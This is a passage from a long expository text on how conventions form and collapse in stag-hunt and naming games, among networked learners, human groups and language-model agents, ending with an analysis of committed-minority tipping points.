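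When 20 agents on a ring each err in 1 per cent of rounds, a mistake takes hold after about eight rounds on average, compared with 730,000 rounds under random matching. The gap widens as the population grows. Two hundred randomly matched agents would keep a Stag convention for about 10⁵³ rounds. If agents on a large ring each reconsider about once a round, half of them have left Stag after about ten rounds, whatever the ring's size, because mistakes start new Hare clusters all along it.

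Returning from an all-Hare ring to Stag is much harder. It can happen only if mistakes leave no two Hare players side by side, which takes ten simultaneous errors among 20 agents. Even then, the remaining Hare players have to reconsider before their Stag neighbours do.

This imbalance makes the prediction of Hare less sensitive to where mistakes come from. On a ring of 20 agents, Stag would become the long-run outcome only if the error rate under Stag were below the tenth power of the rate under Hare, compared with the cube under random matching. On a ring of 200, it would have to be below the hundredth power. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, credits the general argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi.

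Larger neighbourhoods slow the process, but the number of errors needed still doesn't depend on the size of the population. If each agent plays with ten others on each side, six adjacent mistakes are enough, because the agent next to them then has six Hare players among its 20 neighbours, which is more than a quarter.

On a grid, where each agent has four neighbours, Hare needs occasional mistakes to spread. A Stag player beside a straight-edged block of Hare players has three Stag neighbours out of four, exactly the threshold, so it has no reason to switch. If one agent next to the block plays Hare by mistake, the agent beside it has two Hare neighbours and switches, followed by the next one along. Hare can advance by a row for each such mistake. Weidenholzer reports that here, too, the expected wait does not grow with the population.

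The network affects the speed of change more than its long-run direction. Under the logit rule, Young extends the potential function to any network whose links work equally in both directions, weighting each pair by the importance of its link. Because a pair playing Hare has the highest potential, all-Hare has the highest total potential on every such network.

If the belief threshold is below one half, the ring speeds up the spread of Stag instead. For agents that value their partners' payoffs as much as their own, the threshold is 0.375. These agents prefer Stag when one of their two neighbours plays it, so two adjacent Stag players can convert a ring where everyone else plays Hare.

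### Copying success and moving away

Best-response agents at the edge of a Stag cluster stop playing Stag even though the agents inside earn the game's highest payoff. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer studied agents that instead copy the highest earner they can see, and these may behave differently.

Suppose three adjacent Stag players are on a ring of Hare players. The one in the middle earns 4, the two at the edges average 2, and every Hare player earns 3. If agents see only their immediate neighbours, nobody switches. The Stag players at the edges copy the one in the middle, and the Hare players next to them see nobody who earns more than 3. If agents see two places in each direction, the nearest Hare players also see the middle player's 4 and switch to Stag. The cluster then grows until it fills the ring.

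Three adjacent mistakes can therefore establish Stag, while Hare can return only after mistakes break up every run of three Stag players. In a large population, this makes Stag the long-run outcome. The result requires agents to see others' earnings as well as their actions. It also relies on a reasoning error, because a Hare player that copies the agent earning 4 ignores that agent's two Stag neighbours.

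Stag also does better when agents can leave bad partners. In models that Weidenholzer surveys, agents can move between locations. A Stag player that meets Hare players moves away instead of switching to Hare, and the population gathers where others play Stag. If those locations have limited room, some agents remain stuck among Hare players, and both conventions can persist.

### People naming faces

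The best-known human experiment on networks and conventions used a game in which no option is riskier than another. In 2015 Centola and Baronchelli showed pairs of people a picture of a face and gave them 20 seconds to suggest a name for it. Each pair earned a reward if their names matched and paid a small penalty if not. As Young describes it, each trial had 24 to 96 participants and used the same face for all 25 rounds. A fixed network determined who could meet whom, but participants knew only the names that their past partners had given.

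On a ring where each person was linked to the four nearest others, small groups settled on different names. In the run Young reproduces, five local conventions had formed by round 10, with contested borders between them. When everyone could meet everyone, mismatches were more common at first. But in the corresponding run, one name was dominant by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24.

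Borders between names can last on the ring because someone with two neighbours using each name does equally well with either. A border may drift, but nothing pushes it in one direction. In the running example, however, an agent with two neighbours playing Stag and two playing Hare strictly prefers Hare. The experiment shows that local contact can preserve several conventions among people, but it gives no reason to expect a Stag neighbourhood to survive beside a Hare neighbourhood on a ring.

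The number of links a population needs to reach agreement may depend on whether its options are equally good. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (2022) compared replicator dynamics, best response and unconditional imitation in simulations. When the two options were equally good, the population changed from disorder to coordination at a critical level of connectivity.

Populations outside the laboratory can stay divided for a long time. In relativity, physicists must choose whether to give time a positive sign and space a negative sign in the spacetime metric, or the reverse. Both conventions give the same predictions and remain in use. Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, found that physicists tend to keep their own choice from one solo paper to the next, and that their preferences are correlated with those of their co-authors. In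 joint papers, the last author's preference most often prevails. Both conventions therefore persist partly because physicists stay consistent with their own past choices, an influence that a payoff for matching others does not capture.

### Language-model agents on fixed networks

Earlier experiments had found that randomly matched language models can settle on a shared name. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put language model agents on networks and varied how much they remembered. Sixteen agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among ten letters. In each round, a randomly chosen pair of linked agents played, each gaining 100 points if their letters matched and losing 50 if not. Each agent saw its last two, five or ten encounters, including its partners' letters. Without memory, the model chose the ten letters about equally often, so no letter started with an advantage.

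Every agent had exactly three neighbours in all eight networks. Four networks, which the paper calls "decentralized", had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which it calls "centralized", had tighter clusters and longer paths, although no network had a hub with more links than the rest. Each combination of network and memory had 18 runs of 1,600 rounds, so an agent played about 200 times in a run.

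Within about 200 rounds, the typical run was down to three letters or fewer, but only a minority had reached a single letter. The table shows the share of encounters that matched in the last 50 rounds and how long the number of letters in use took to settle at its final level.

| Network | Encounters remembered | Matches at the end | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths, little clustering | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
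| | 5 | 91.5% | 482 |
| | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Tight clusters, long paths | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| | 5 | 90.6% | 284 |
| | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A population could settle with several letters still in use, so settling does not mean agreement. The tightly clustered networks kept more letters in use than the others, and longer memory left more letters in both kinds of network. At a memory of ten, the clustered networks settled about three times as fast and their agents matched slightly more often, but they ended up more divided.

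A high match rate can hide this division. Each network has 24 links, so if failures occur only between agents with different letters, a match rate of 89 per cent means that on average between two and three links join such agents. An operator who checked only whether pairs of agents worked well together would see few problems, even though the population had no common standard. The failures fell mostly on agents that connected separate parts of a network. In all eight networks, these agents matched less often than their peers, and the gap was smallest with the shortest memory.

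Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that memory has opposite effects on settling time in the two kinds of network because it preserves different evidence in each. In a tight cluster, an agent's partners mostly use the same letter, so a longer record makes the agent more certain of that letter. In a network with short paths, an agent sees letters from all over the population, and a longer record keeps letters that others have already dropped. This explanation fits the results for bridging agents, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism.

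The agents had to answer with only a letter, without reasoning first, which may have made them slower to notice that a partner had changed. To check whether the behaviour was specific to Gemini, the researchers showed 240 of its decisions to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter 95 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94 per cent. The models agreed strongly on single choices, though small differences could still add up over a whole run.

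### How memory preserves early encounters

When an agent makes its second choice, its only evidence is its first encounter. If its first partner names Q, the agent has reason to try Q with its other neighbours, who then remember Q too. An accidental early choice can therefore spread through a neighbourhood before the agents there learn what more distant agents have chosen. That choice keeps influencing each agent for as long as it stays in the agent's memory.

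The same reasoning applies to the running example, but the safe action changes the numbers. Suppose an agent's memory is full of one action, and the agent uses each action's share of its memory as the probability that its next partner will choose that action. The table shows how many encounters in a row with the other action would change the agent's choice.

| Encounters remembered | From one letter to another | From Stag to Hare | From Hare to Stag |
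|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

A longer memory protects a Stag convention from isolated mistakes. If partners slip to Hare in 1 per cent of encounters, an agent that remembers two encounters has a 2 per cent chance of remembering enough slips to abandon Stag. For an agent that remembers ten, the chance is about 0.01 per cent. But a longer memory also makes it harder for a population to recover from a bad start. An agent with an unlimited memory whose first five partners played Hare would need to meet 16 Stag partners in a row before it switched to Stag. Until then it would play Hare, giving its own partners reason to do the same.

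The naming results may therefore be a poor guide to how much memory a designer should give agents in an assurance game. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert recommend shorter memory and better mixing when the goal is a common standard, and their evidence supports this when agents choose between arbitrary letters. In a stag hunt, agents with short memory can forget a bad start more easily, but they can also abandon a good convention after a single defection.

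Better mixing could also help Hare spread. On networks like theirs, if one of an agent's three neighbours plays Hare, only 67 per cent of its neighbours play Stag, which is below the threshold. If agents respond only to what their neighbours are currently doing, two linked Hare players would eventually turn the whole network to Hare.

A tightly knit group can keep hunting stag even when its outside partners play Hare. Suppose an agent hunts stag only if more than three quarters of its partners do. If ten agents all deal with one another and each also has two outside partners who play Hare, nine of each agent's 11 partners hunt stag, or 82 per cent, so the group keeps hunting stag. With four outside partners each, the share would fall to 69 per cent and the group would switch to Hare. The clustering that left the naming game divided could therefore allow some agents to go on cooperating in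 an assurance game. The group will not necessarily convert outsiders, since the same threshold applies to each outsider's own partners.

### Watching others in a stag hunt

An agent may be able to observe different agents from the ones it plays with. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied only what agents could observe. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, played a stag hunt together for 20 rounds. Stag paid each agent 20 if all ten chose it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always paid 12. Stag was the better choice only if an agent thought there was more than a 60 per cent chance that all nine others would choose it. If the others choose independently, each must be about 94 per cent likely to choose Stag.

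Every agent saw its own history, whether the last hunt had succeeded, and how many agents had chosen Hare. After the first round, the experimenters could add links that showed an agent the past actions of particular others, but never their payoffs. They tried between 0 and 90 links and ran each condition 12 times. With 90 links, every agent could observe every other agent.

A group's score was its total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. A group that always hunted stag would score about 2,566, and one that always hunted hare about 1,540. Groups with no added links averaged 2,082 and groups with all 90 averaged 2,408, but scores showed no significant trend as links increased (*p* = 0.58). The arrangement of 40 links also made no significant difference (*p* = 0.076). Two communities joined by a bridge had the highest average, 2,536, though this arrangement did worst in the games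 where agents could profit from others' efforts.

Other things being equal, an agent moved strongly towards what the agents it observed had done in the previous round, and hardly responded to the particular actions of those it could not observe. The tendency to follow observed agents was stronger in the stag hunt than in the other five games. In a public-goods game, where each agent gains by contributing less, it appears to have spread low contributions. The group's score fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 when all agents were linked to each other.

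Any such effect could only be small in the stag hunt because most groups already cooperated. Ilami and Heydari made the hunt succeed only if all ten agents joined, because the model coordinated too easily when fewer were needed. The prompt also included a statement that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on Stag, and this statement may have served as a shared recommendation.

Twelve runs per condition are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect. When the experimenters allowed the equivalent of 25 links but revealed most of the information late, groups earned an average of 1,247, less than they would have earned by always hunting hare. When the links were spread evenly over time, groups averaged 1,857. Even a difference that large could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

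Another reason for the weak effect is that the names of the defectors added little useful information. The hunt needed everyone, so an agent's payoff depended only on whether anyone else chose Hare, and every agent already learned how many had done so. The names would matter much more if each agent hunted only with its neighbours, because a count for the whole population would not show whether the defectors were among its partners.

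## What language-model agents do in coordination and assurance games

The language models in the experiments below keep the same weights throughout a game, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its weights after each reward. Before each choice, a program writes the rules and a record of past rounds into the model's prompt, the text to which it responds. A different record can change the model's choice. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect is lost if the program deletes the record.

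*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a four-player stag hunt in which Stag yields 10 if all four agents choose it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always yields 3. Before each choice, every agent broadcasts a non-binding one-word message. Each game lasts five rounds, and agents see all messages, actions and payoffs from earlier rounds of the same game but nothing from previous games.

An agent's first choice, made without any history, depends on its training and on how the prompt describes the game. If many copies of one model play the running example and each sees the whole population's choices, rewording the prompt can change which convention they reach by moving the first-round share of Stag players across 75 per cent.

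Agents that see only their own encounters need an even higher initial share of Stag players to settle on Stag. In a population where 80 per cent play Stag, only about half of the agents will have met three Stag players after three encounters. For the others, at most two-thirds of encounters were with Stag players, which is below the belief threshold of 0.75. They will switch to Hare unless the model also considers something besides those encounters, such as a general expectation that others cooperate.

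### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied a game in which no option is better than another. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from 24 copies of a model. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if not. The prompt listed both players' choices and the points scored in the agent's last five encounters. It did not mention a population, so the agents had no reason to aim for a letter that everyone would share.

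Most early encounters failed. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly displaced the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 all reached a shared letter by about round 15, with rounds scaled to population size. Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Populations of 200 and populations choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Random matching probably helped the agents settle on one letter, because no group could interact only with its own members. Some populations on Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's fixed networks settled with several letters still in use. But the two studies also used different models, and Ashery and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before each choice.

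### How unbiased agents become biased together

Some letters won much more often than others, whereas each should win about equally often if all were equally attractive. The favourites differed between models. The order of the letters in the prompt can't explain this, because the program shuffled it for every agent at every encounter.

This is partly because some models prefer certain letters from the start. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly opened with A, and the population always settled on it. But favourites also emerged where Ashery and colleagues found no initial preference. To see how, they cut the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent did after each possible history.

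With an empty history, the agent chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. If the letters matched in the first encounter, the agent repeated its letter in the second about 99 per cent of the time. If they did not match, it switched to its partner's letter about 97 per cent of the time. These responses roughly balanced out, so M's share was still close to half.

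The imbalance appeared at the third choice. Each row of the table compares two histories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns.

| First two encounters | Chooses M after last seeing M | Chooses Q after last seeing Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 85% | 45% |
| A success, then a failure | 94% | 84% |
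| A failure, then a success | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two successes | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The agent chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight histories. About four fifths of the excess over 50 per cent came from agents that had failed twice, once with each letter. They had little reason from their record to prefer either one.

A six-point tilt is enough to decide the outcome of the naming game because the threshold is one half. Once more than half of the choices are M, an agent that picks M is more likely to match, and agents that match almost always repeat their letter. In the running example, the share playing Stag must exceed 75 per cent for the population to settle on Stag, so an evenly split population would still settle on Hare after a six-point tilt towards Stag. The same tilt would change the outcome if 72 per cent were already playing Stag.

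Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias in agents that are individually unbiased. Agents with an empty history are unbiased, but the table shows that even a single agent is biased in how it responds to its record. A developer who tests one agent with an empty history will miss this bias, but could find it by giving the agent invented histories and swapping the letters. The effect also appeared in models without fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so fine-tuning cannot be its only source.

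### Withdrawing money from a fund

The letters in the naming game were equally good, but investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund can settle on either a good or a bad equilibrium. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used such a game to compare language models with Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of each action's payoff. An earlier draft, *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025), describes the design in detail.

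The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to redeem their share now or wait. Redeeming pays 1 for certain. If *n* investors redeem, waiting pays on average

2θ × (50 − *n*(1 + λ)) / (50 − *n*).

Here θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy, and λ is the extra cost of selling assets in a hurry. When λ is 0.25, an investor does better to wait if θ is above about 0.76 and to redeem if θ is below 0.5, whatever the others do. Between those values the investors are in an assurance game, with waiting as Stag and redeeming as Hare. At θ = 0.6, waiting pays 1.2 if everyone waits and about 0.79 if all the others redeem. Waiting is better as long as fewer than 20 of the other 29 investors redeem.

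The Q-learners played 500,000 rounds. In one version of the game, where the fund held shares and waiting paid the amount in the formula with certainty, they mostly coordinated on the risk-dominant action. In this example, that action is redeeming when θ is below about 0.56 and waiting when it is above.

In the other version, the fund held bonds that paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. The average payoffs were unchanged, but the learners redeemed far more often, including when θ was above 0.76, where waiting is better even if everyone else redeems.

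Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems, so that waiting pays 2 four times in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.6. A Q-learner in this experiment moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. Five zeros in a row lower an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The learner then redeems except when it explores, so it rarely receives the payoffs that would correct the estimate. Exploration becomes rarer as training goes on, so the estimate can stay too low permanently.

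Even with no other active investors, a single Q-learner redeemed too often from the bond fund. Most of the excess therefore came from how the algorithm handles risky payoffs rather than from uncertainty about what other investors would do.

The language models received the rules and the value of θ in their prompts rather than learning from thousands of payoffs, and they responded to shares and bonds alike. When the economy was strong, they never redeemed. At intermediate values of θ, where both outcomes are equilibria, some copies of the same model redeemed and others waited, even with the same instructions.

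To find out why, Anand and colleagues had a language model read each investor's written reasoning for what it expected the others to do. Those expectations differed much more between copies in the intermediate range than outside it. The method assumes that the written reasoning reflects what produced the choice, which may not always be true. But the pattern fits the theory, because the prompt gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other in the intermediate range.

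The experimenters then gave each investor a private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ. In theory, this removes the ambiguity. An investor whose reading is a little above 0.5 knows that some others have probably seen a value below 0.5 and will redeem, which is a reason to redeem too. The same reasoning applies to an investor with a slightly higher reading, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning applies downwards from 0.76, where waiting is safe. When λ is 0.25, the two lines of reasoning meet at about 0.57, so investors should redeem below that point and wait above it. Private readings brought the language models' expectations closer together and led them to take the same action, but did not have this effect on the Q-learners.

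Copies of one model can disagree even when they read the same prompt, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. The effect of a split depends on the payoffs. If half of the investors wait at θ = 0.6, waiting is still the better choice, and agents who saw the result would move towards waiting. In the running example, an even split leads to Hare, so a model that is undecided at the start will tend to end up choosing Hare.

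### A stag hunt with false reports

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in a stag hunt where some of the agents' reports were false. Each group normally consisted of copies of one model. Stag yielded 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 if not, while Hare always yielded 2. The agents chose in turn, each after reading the earlier agents' reports.

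The study looks most closely at a game with five agents in which the hunt needs at least three. Stag is the better choice for an agent if there is at least an even chance that two or more of the other four will join. If the others choose independently, each needs to be only about 39 per cent likely to play Stag. That figure would be 54 per cent with the payoffs of the running example, so this was a fairly easy test.

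At the start of each run, the simulator picked some agents at random to corrupt. Whenever one of these agents chose an action, the simulator reversed it, asked the same model to write a justification for the reversed action, and showed both to the group. The reversed action also counted towards the hunt. Nobody told the other agents that this might happen.

Liu and colleagues measured the success of hunts both by the actions the agents originally chose and by the public actions. When the share of corrupted agents rose from one in five to four in five, success fell from 97 to 78 per cent by the original actions and from 97 to 12 per cent by the public actions.

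Most of the larger fall would happen even if no agent changed its behaviour. Suppose all five agents always choose Stag, whatever they read. With one or two corrupted agents, at least three public Stag choices remain and the hunt succeeds. With three corrupted agents, only two remain and every hunt fails, so public success drops from 100 per cent to zero. With four, public success can rise above zero only when at least two of the corrupted agents choose Hare and the simulator turns those choices into Stag.

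The fall from 97 to 78 per cent reflects the agents' choices, but the full effect of corruption is unknown because the study had no uncorrupted five-player groups. Even at the lowest level of corruption, some agents had read a reversed report before choosing. The uncorrupted runs used pairs, in which five of the seven models always earned the maximum of 4. Success was easier still in some of these pairs because they needed only one Stag player.

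The payoffs suggest that the agents kept choosing Stag for too long. In the five-player setting, uncorrupted agents earned an average of 1.70 per turn when three in five agents were corrupted and 1.44 when four in five were. Choosing Hare would have earned them 2 every turn. An agent that has seen several hunts fail has good reason to switch to Hare, even if it doesn't know why they failed.

Two features of the design may explain this persistence. Each game lasted at most four rounds, which left little time to learn from failure. The prompt also gave each agent the goal of helping the group coordinate on the "best equilibrium", which comes close to recommending Stag. Ilami and Heydari's prompt gave similar encouragement. High cooperation rates under such prompts cannot be attributed to the model alone, and an operator who left out the encouragement could see a lower rate.

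The agents responded to one another's public reports, and were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag if all the earlier reports were Stag than if none were. Liu and colleagues also compared the choices with a simple rule. Under this rule, an agent estimates the chance that any other agent will play Stag as the share of Stag reports so far in the round, and chooses Stag if the estimate is above the threshold. The rule matched 83 per cent of choices. This figure alone is weak evidence that agents follow a threshold, because a model that always chose Stag would also match the rule whenever the reports were favourable. Stronger evidence is that six of the seven models became more likely to choose Stag as the estimate rose past the threshold. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

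### Assigned identities and wording

Developers often give an agent a role in its prompt, and the role can affect the agent's choices more than the payoffs do. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each agent chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. The experimenters varied whether the prompt described the role's motives and whether it included a payoff table for all 16 combinations of actions.

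One study used 53 scenarios. In 41, the outcome in which all four agents act for the environment was an equilibrium, for instance because a carbon tax made pollution unprofitable. In the other 12, the equilibrium was the opposite outcome, which the study calls the tragedy of the commons. In one of these, an embargo on imported parts made clean production impossible.

The table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium with and without the description of motives, when the payoffs were visible or hidden.

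| Model | Green scenarios: no motives, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios: no motives, payoffs visible | Tragedy scenarios: no motives, payoffs visible | Tragedy scenarios: all other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | 90% | near 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | 65% | near 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |

When the prompt described the agents' motives, nearly every equilibrium they reached was the green one, even when they also saw the payoffs. The two Qwen models reached the tragedy equilibrium often in only one condition, where they saw the payoffs but no description of motives. A few sentences describing the agents' character could change how often they reached an equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points.

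Manoranjan and Gaikwad interpret the change as a switch from playing a role to following incentives. That is hard to accept in full because of the green scenarios, where the payoffs supported the green outcome. When Qwen2.5 32B was shown those payoffs without a description of motives, the agents failed to reach any equilibrium in five of six runs. The model may have struggled to read a table with 64 payoffs, or it may have expected the other agents to choose badly. All four models are also small, and larger ones may handle such a table better.

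The experiment also differs from an assurance game, which has two equilibria, because each scenario made only one of the two named outcomes an equilibrium. It mostly tests whether agents follow incentives, and is indirect evidence about how they choose between two stable outcomes. Wording could matter more in that choice, because the payoffs in a stag hunt support either action, depending on what an agent expects the others to do. A role that suggests trust or suspicion may therefore determine the agent's choice without having to override its incentives.

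Manoranjan and Gaikwad also rewrote each role description in seven ways without changing the payoffs. A scenario then produced 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes on average, and sometimes as many as five. They attribute the variety to the wording, but their statistical test compared the models with one another, so it does not show how much of the variety would have appeared from running the same wording seven times.

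### Mixed groups and the choice of model

Agents from different developers may start with different expectations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across providers and generations, and its title states the main finding. Its games include two stag hunts, with belief thresholds of two thirds and three quarters. Such comparisons suggest that training affects how readily a model cooperates, but they can't show which part of training is responsible, because released models differ in size, data and fine-tuning at once.

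If one model opens with Stag and another with Hare, the result in a mixed population depends on the share of each. In the running example, a population with 70 per cent of the first model and 30 per cent of the second starts below the threshold, so agents that respond to payoffs would move to Hare. A population made up only of the first model would have stayed at Stag.

There is little direct evidence from stag hunts on whether mixing models changes how often hunts succeed. Liu and colleagues ran a small comparison with three of their models, under corruption. In the first round, 60 per cent of hunts succeeded in single-model groups and 67 per cent in mixed groups. In the second round, about 70 and 61 per cent did. None of the differences was statistically significant, and there were too few matched runs to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

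The mix of models can also change even if no model learns, because operators replace the ones that do badly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) simulates this with results from a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must reach a contribution target or risk losing what its members have kept. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. All members of a group share its success or failure, so the member that contributes least always ends up ahead of the others. Groups selected this way reached the target less often than groups of models picked at random.

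In larger populations, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when the risk was moderate or high. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won there too. The winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate model, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would spread in practice.

Comparing agents only with their own partners has the same effect in the running example. In a pair of Stag players both get 4, so neither is ahead. In a mixed pair the Hare player gets 3 and the Stag player gets nothing. An operator who ranks agents against their partners will therefore never see a Stag player ahead, but will sometimes see a Hare player ahead. An operator who compares whole pairs will see that two Stag players earn 8 and two Hare players earn 6. The operators' choice of comparison could therefore decide which convention survives, even if every model's behaviour is fixed.

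### Whether the models recognise the game

Models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of the stag hunt from textbooks, papers and web pages. A model that recognises the game may choose Stag because those texts describe mutual cooperation as the best outcome. It might then behave differently in a business negotiation with the same payoffs. The fund game may be less affected because its story and formula hide its resemblance to the stag hunt, though the training data will also include descriptions of bank runs.

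Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) defined a family of 883,320 new strategic games by varying features such as the available choices and the size of a bonus. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. GPT-4o agents given instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning assigned, on average, 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as GPT-4o did without such instructions.

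That study tested how well models predict people, so its results do not show how agents would treat one another. But its sampling method would suit assurance games. An experimenter could generate thousands of games with different payoffs, stories and group sizes, then test agents on a random sample. The results would hold for the whole family of games, within a margin of error, rather than depend on one famous example.

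Experiments should also control for the names of the actions. In the naming game, populations were biased toward some single letters even though the letters had no bearing on the payoffs. "Stag", "Hare", "cooperate" and "defect" carry much more meaning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes a similar control for another coordination game, swapping which option favours which player. In a stag hunt, the equivalent would be to call the risky action "Hare" and the safe one "Stag". Agents that kept choosing "Stag" after the swap would be following the word rather than the payoffs.

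Stag hunts as short as those of Liu and colleagues or Ilami and Heydari could not test how long a convention lasts, even with new games and neutral names. A 20-round game can show which convention a group of agents first moves towards, but a group that would abandon Stag after a thousand rounds would look the same as one that would keep it for a million.

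## How a committed minority can overturn a convention

Random mistakes seldom move a large population to a new convention, because many agents have to make them at about the same time. Agents who depart from the convention on purpose, and keep doing so, can wait for the others to respond. A committed minority is a group of agents who always play the same action. Its critical mass is the smallest size at which it moves the rest of the population to its convention. This is sometimes more than half the population, so the term "minority" is used loosely.

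### Deriving the critical mass

Suppose everyone in a large population plays Hare, and then some agents commit to Stag. If the other agents know how the whole population plays, none of them gains by switching to Stag until the committed agents make up 75 per cent of the population. Overturning an all-Stag population takes only 25 per cent committed to Hare.

Agents usually know much less than this. Suppose each learner makes its best reply to five random past encounters, which means playing Stag only if at least four of them were Stag. If a share *x* of all play is Stag, the probability of this is

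*f*(*x*) = 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵ = 5*x*⁴ − 4*x*⁵.

Let *c* be the share of agents committed to Stag. The other 1 − *c* play Stag with probability *f*(*x*), so the population is at rest when *x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*x*), or

*c* = (*x* − *f*(*x*)) / (1 − *f*(*x*)) = 1 − 1/(1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ − 4*x*⁴).

This gives the committed share that would hold Stag play steady at each level *x*. As *x* increases, that share rises from zero to a maximum of 0.397, or about 40 per cent, when 58 per cent of all play is Stag, and then falls. The maximum is the critical mass because, with any larger committed share, the only resting point is everyone playing Stag.

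In the reverse case everyone starts at Stag and a share *c* commits to Hare. Two Hares in five are now enough to make a learner defect. If *y* is the share of Hare in all play, the same steps give

*c* = 1 − 1/((1 − *y*)³(1 + 4*y*)),

which is largest at *y* = 1/16, where *c* is 0.029. About 3 per cent of agents committed to Hare can therefore overturn a Stag convention.

When 2 per cent of agents are committed to Hare, Hare settles at just under 3 per cent of play and the convention of playing Stag holds. When 5 per cent are committed, which is one agent in a group of 20, the convention collapses. If every learner draws a fresh sample each round, Hare's share of play rises from 5 per cent to 7, 9, 12, 15, 21, 32, 53 and then 86 per cent over successive rounds.

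### Why Stag is easier to overturn

The belief threshold explains part of the gap between 40 and 3 per cent. Even when agents see everything, overturning a convention takes 75 per cent committed agents for Stag and 25 per cent for Hare. Small samples lower both figures, because some learners happen to meet several committed agents and join them, and other learners then see more agents making that choice. The effect is much larger for Hare, because a learner who sees five encounters switches to Hare after meeting two committed agents but needs to meet four to switch to Stag. If 10 per cent of agents are committed, the chance of meeting at least two is 8 per cent, and the chance of meeting at least four is 0.05 per cent.

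The table applies the same calculation to other thresholds and sample sizes.

| Belief threshold | Encounters each learner sees | Committed to Stag, to overturn Hare | Committed to Hare, to overturn Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 50% | any |
| 0.75 | 5 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 53% | 4% |
| 0.75 | whole population | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.375 | 5 | 3% | 40% |

The critical mass for overturning Hare is higher with two encounters than with five because a learner that sees only two needs both to be Stag. Small changes in payoffs may leave the critical mass unchanged. With samples of five, for example, every threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 requires four Stags, so the critical mass is the same. At a threshold of 0.375, which applies to agents that give their partner's payoff equal weight, the two figures for the running example swap.

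### A tipping point in human groups

Before 2018, estimates of the critical mass needed to change a social convention came from models and observation, and ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola, Becker and colleagues measured it directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. The groups played a face-naming game like the one in Centola and Baronchelli's 2015 experiment, with partners drawn at random, and each group soon agreed on a name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name.

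In the five groups with a committed minority below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. The other five groups had minorities of 25 to 31 per cent, and in each of them most of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger one succeeded. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the tipping point for these groups lay between the two.

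Centola and colleagues had predicted a value in this range from a model in which people choose the best reply to the encounters they remember. With a memory of 12 encounters, which fits how the participants behaved, the critical mass in their simulations of large populations was 24.3 per cent. The formula above gives 24.2 per cent for the same memory and a threshold of one half, if learners break ties at random. This agreement is a reason to trust the method, but not to treat 25 per cent as a constant, because the critical mass in the model depends on memory length. Centola and colleagues also say they do not expect the value to be universal.

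### When groups keep a harmful norm

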